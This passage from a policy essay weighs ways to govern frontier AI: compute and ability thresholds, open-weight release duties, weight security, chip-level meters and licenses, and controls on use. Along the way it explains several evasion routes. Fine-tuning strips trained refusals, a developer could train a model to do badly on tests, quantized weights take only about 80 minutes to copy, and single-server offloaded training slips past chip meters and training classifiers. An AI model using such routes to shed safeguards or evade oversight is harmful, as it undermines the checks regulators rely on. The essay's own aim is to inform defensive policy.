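where H converts dollars into operations and A converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve H and better algorithms improve A. Both changes have two effects. The access effect lets someone reach a given performance with less money. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets someone who spends the same amount as before get a better model. The largest developers benefit from it too, so they normally discover new abilities first, while older abilities spread to everyone else. Governments can use the time in between to prepare defenses.

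There are exceptions. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it has for recognizing handwritten digits, the leaders can't pull further ahead, so others catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also appear first in small specialized models.

Open weights are a more serious problem for this argument, because the basic version of the model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to train a model with a dangerous new ability. A server with eight B200s can do about 2.3 × 10^23 operations in a year. If algorithms improve threefold each year, it would be nearly three and a half years before a year-long run on that server could reproduce the ability. But if the company publishes the weights, the server's owner can just download them. Even when companies keep their weights secret, comparable open models have lately followed within three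 to ten months, depending on the test.

Pilz and colleagues recognize this and describe publishing weights as immediate and irreversible diffusion. Their argument for watching the frontier still holds, but publishing weights leaves much less time to prepare defenses. When OpenAI tried to make GPT-OSS-120B dangerous, the resulting model was at most roughly as capable as the company's closed model o3, which fits the expectation that the largest developers stay ahead. Governments can therefore use tests of those developers' new models as early warning of what retrained open models may be able to do months later, but the threshold gives governments no control over the retraining.

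Memory-saving methods also differ from the efficiency gains in this account. A better training algorithm helps large and small developers alike, while offloading mainly helps people who are short of chips. Offloading therefore has an access effect but very little performance effect, and it makes retraining more accessible rather than pretraining.

### Triggers based on measured ability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use tests to trigger safeguards. Under each company's safety framework, a model that reaches a certain ability needs stronger security and limits on deployment. The US government also selects models for voluntary review under the June 2026 order based on their ability in cyber operations.

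*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how a numerical trigger could work for AI that automates AI research. It measures how fast a company's models improve on an index of many benchmarks and sets the trigger at five times a baseline rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 161. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 152 two months earlier, so the rate was 54 points a year, or 3.3 times the baseline. Measured from the earlier Opus 4.5, the rate was 2.7 times the baseline. Both rates are below the trigger, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on which earlier model is used for comparison.

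Tests can detect what an operation count misses, including the effect of a short fine-tuning run that greatly improves one dangerous skill. But they can only be run once a model exists. Heim and Koessler add that results vary with the wording of the questions, that testers can rarely prove an ability is absent, and that a company could train a model to do badly on the tests. A regulator also needs experts and access to the model to check the company's results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best, but acknowledges problems with any cutoff based on time. These difficulties help explain why laws more often use compute, revenue or spending for thresholds.

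Developers also can't plan to meet criteria that are unclear. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified.

Memory-saving methods don't affect a model's score, but they increase the number of models to test. If a thorough evaluation took one expert a week, testing the more than 80,000 modified Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024 would have taken about 1,600 years of work. An ability trigger is practical for a few hundred important models, or for a suspicious one that investigators have already found, but not for every model that people fine-tune at home.

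### Rules for large developers as companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring a frontier developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. An entity-based law could cover a developer's security, its internal use of unreleased models and the small models it distills from large ones, whether or not any single training run crosses a threshold.

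US officials are also considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, which would be run with the industry and set binding rules for all frontier developers. Under the model described in a Lawfare article, the organization would enforce its rules directly, and a company could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the organization or that it would stifle innovation. But voluntary commitments have a poor record. According to ARI, all three leading developers have dropped or sidestepped some of their own safety promises since 2024, and no law requires their safety practices to be adequate.

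The main weakness of this approach is that it can miss capable companies that don't spend much. At $4 per hour, DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 would cost about $11 million. The company spent more than that in total, but a limit in the hundreds of millions of dollars could still miss a developer with a similar budget. A national law also has limited power over foreign companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are among the strongest.

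A large company can't use offloading to escape such a law, because neither its revenue nor its total spending depends much on where it stores training data. But a law based on revenue or spending also wouldn't cover someone who retrains an open model on a single server. It could still address that case indirectly by making the original developer responsible for risks from publishing the weights.

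### Duties before publishing weights

Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer limit what others do with it. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers at first. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a broader proposal, noting that company frameworks and compute thresholds mostly do not specify who may have access to an ability once a model has it. Regulators could use the same tests and thresholds to assign different levels of access.

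A release rule could require the developer to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure the result, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS-120B. It could also require the developer to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which delayed relearning in O'Brien and colleagues' tests but didn't prevent it. The rule would deal with harmful fine-tuning before anyone outside the company had the weights, so nobody would need to find the later runs. It would also address the small modifications that the EU's one-third rule leaves out.

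The computing needed would be small for a large developer. A month of fine-tuning on eight B200s takes about 1.9 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2 percent of a pretraining run of 10^25. Good test data and experts would probably cost more. The greater drawback is that a rule that delayed or prevented many releases would sacrifice some of the benefits of openness. Outside researchers use published weights to study models and find their flaws, and businesses use them to avoid depending on one supplier.

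Memory-saving methods make a release rule more useful but harder to satisfy. The developer has to assume anyone with one server, or a few hundred dollars to rent one, can try to remove the safeguards. A test that covers a single short run would miss what thousands of people might discover by trying different data. Better fine-tuning methods may appear after the release, when it is too late to change the decision. The rule would also have to apply in China as well as in the US and Europe, or people could download a model published elsewhere.

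### Security for unreleased weights

Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or terrorist groups may try to steal the weights of advanced models. A thief gets the model's abilities without a training run, so regulators could not detect the theft through a compute threshold or a limit on clusters. The 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act both attached security-related duties to their compute thresholds.

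Compute thresholds work well for this purpose because a developer knows the approximate number of operations before training, so it can have security in place before there is anything worth stealing. Heim and Koessler would let the developer relax these measures if later tests showed the model was harmless.

Memory-saving methods make model weights easier to steal and easier to use once stolen. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of Kimi K2's size takes up 2,080 GB, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 4.6 hours. The 4-bit version takes up 590 GB and needs about 80 minutes, which leaves the company less time to notice the transfer. A thief could then train an adapter on one server, without buying or renting a large cluster that might attract attention.

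Strong security costs money and can slow research by making it harder for staff to access the weights they need for their work. It protects only closed models. Once a company or a thief publishes the weights, stronger security for the original copy achieves nothing.

### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want chips to record or limit their own activity. Ansari examined 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each was to practical use. The table applies five of them to a fine-tuning run on one chip or server. The last column is an inference from the earlier calculations, not part of Ansari's ratings.

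| Mechanism | Readiness | Use against a small run |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Available now | Show who rented the chips, but not what the model learned |
| Software that locates a chip by signal delay | Near-term | Shows where the chip is |
| A meter on the chip that counts operations | Needs research | Counts the run, but can't tell whether it is dangerous |
| A license that the chip must renew to keep working | Needs research | Can stop all work on the chip |
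| Limits on links between chips, built into the hardware | Speculative | No effect on a run that uses one chip |

Ansari describes several designs for a meter. In one, by Petrie, each chip contains thousands of tiny security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables part of the chip until it receives a new license. Ten thousand such blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of those on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but their makers designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

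A meter would still count operations during offloading, because the arithmetic takes place on the chip even if the weights come from host memory. The problem is that the runs are small. The billion-token fine-tune of Kimi K2 would use only 1.6 percent of the operations that one H100 can do in a year at 40 percent utilization. A limit low enough to stop that run would also stop almost any useful work on the chip. Limits on the links between chips are even less useful, because MegaTrain and similar systems can train on one GPU that exchanges data only with its own host.

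Software can help distinguish training from other work. In one set of tests, classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but the cloud users weren't trying to hide anything. Training that offloads to host memory on one machine produces no traffic between servers and may leave the GPU idle for long periods, so it could look different from the large runs that classifiers were trained to recognize.

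Another existing feature, confidential computing, lets an H100's user prove to someone else which software the chip is running. It could one day let a developer show that a run followed agreed rules without revealing the data. The versions Ansari reviewed didn't support jobs spread over several GPUs, so they would suit a small fine-tuning run better than a frontier one. But the feature helps only if the user wants to prove something or the law requires proof.

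Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they started now, the features would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips sold before then would lack them. Governments that import chips may also refuse hardware that another country could disable remotely. An owner with a well-equipped laboratory could probably tamper with individual chips, so Ansari recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find later.

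### Controls where people use models

Controls on use can catch dangerous requests even if a model's training never crossed a threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models. Commercial providers already operate the technical basis for 15 of them, so this approach is closer to practical use than most controls built into chips. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly with Ansari on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

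A control that has a technical basis can still fail against a determined opponent. Ansari found no control adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning also removes controls inside the model, such as trained refusals, although a provider can keep external ones, such as suspending an account. Monitoring individual requests intrudes much further on customers' privacy than recording how many chips they rent.

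These controls depend on a provider that runs the model and follows the rules. A fine-tuning service can keep monitoring a model that the customer runs on its servers, but it has no further control if the customer downloads the adapter and combines it with a 4-bit copy of the open model on a private server. Quantization makes this easier, so memory-saving methods weaken controls on use as well as hardware limits.
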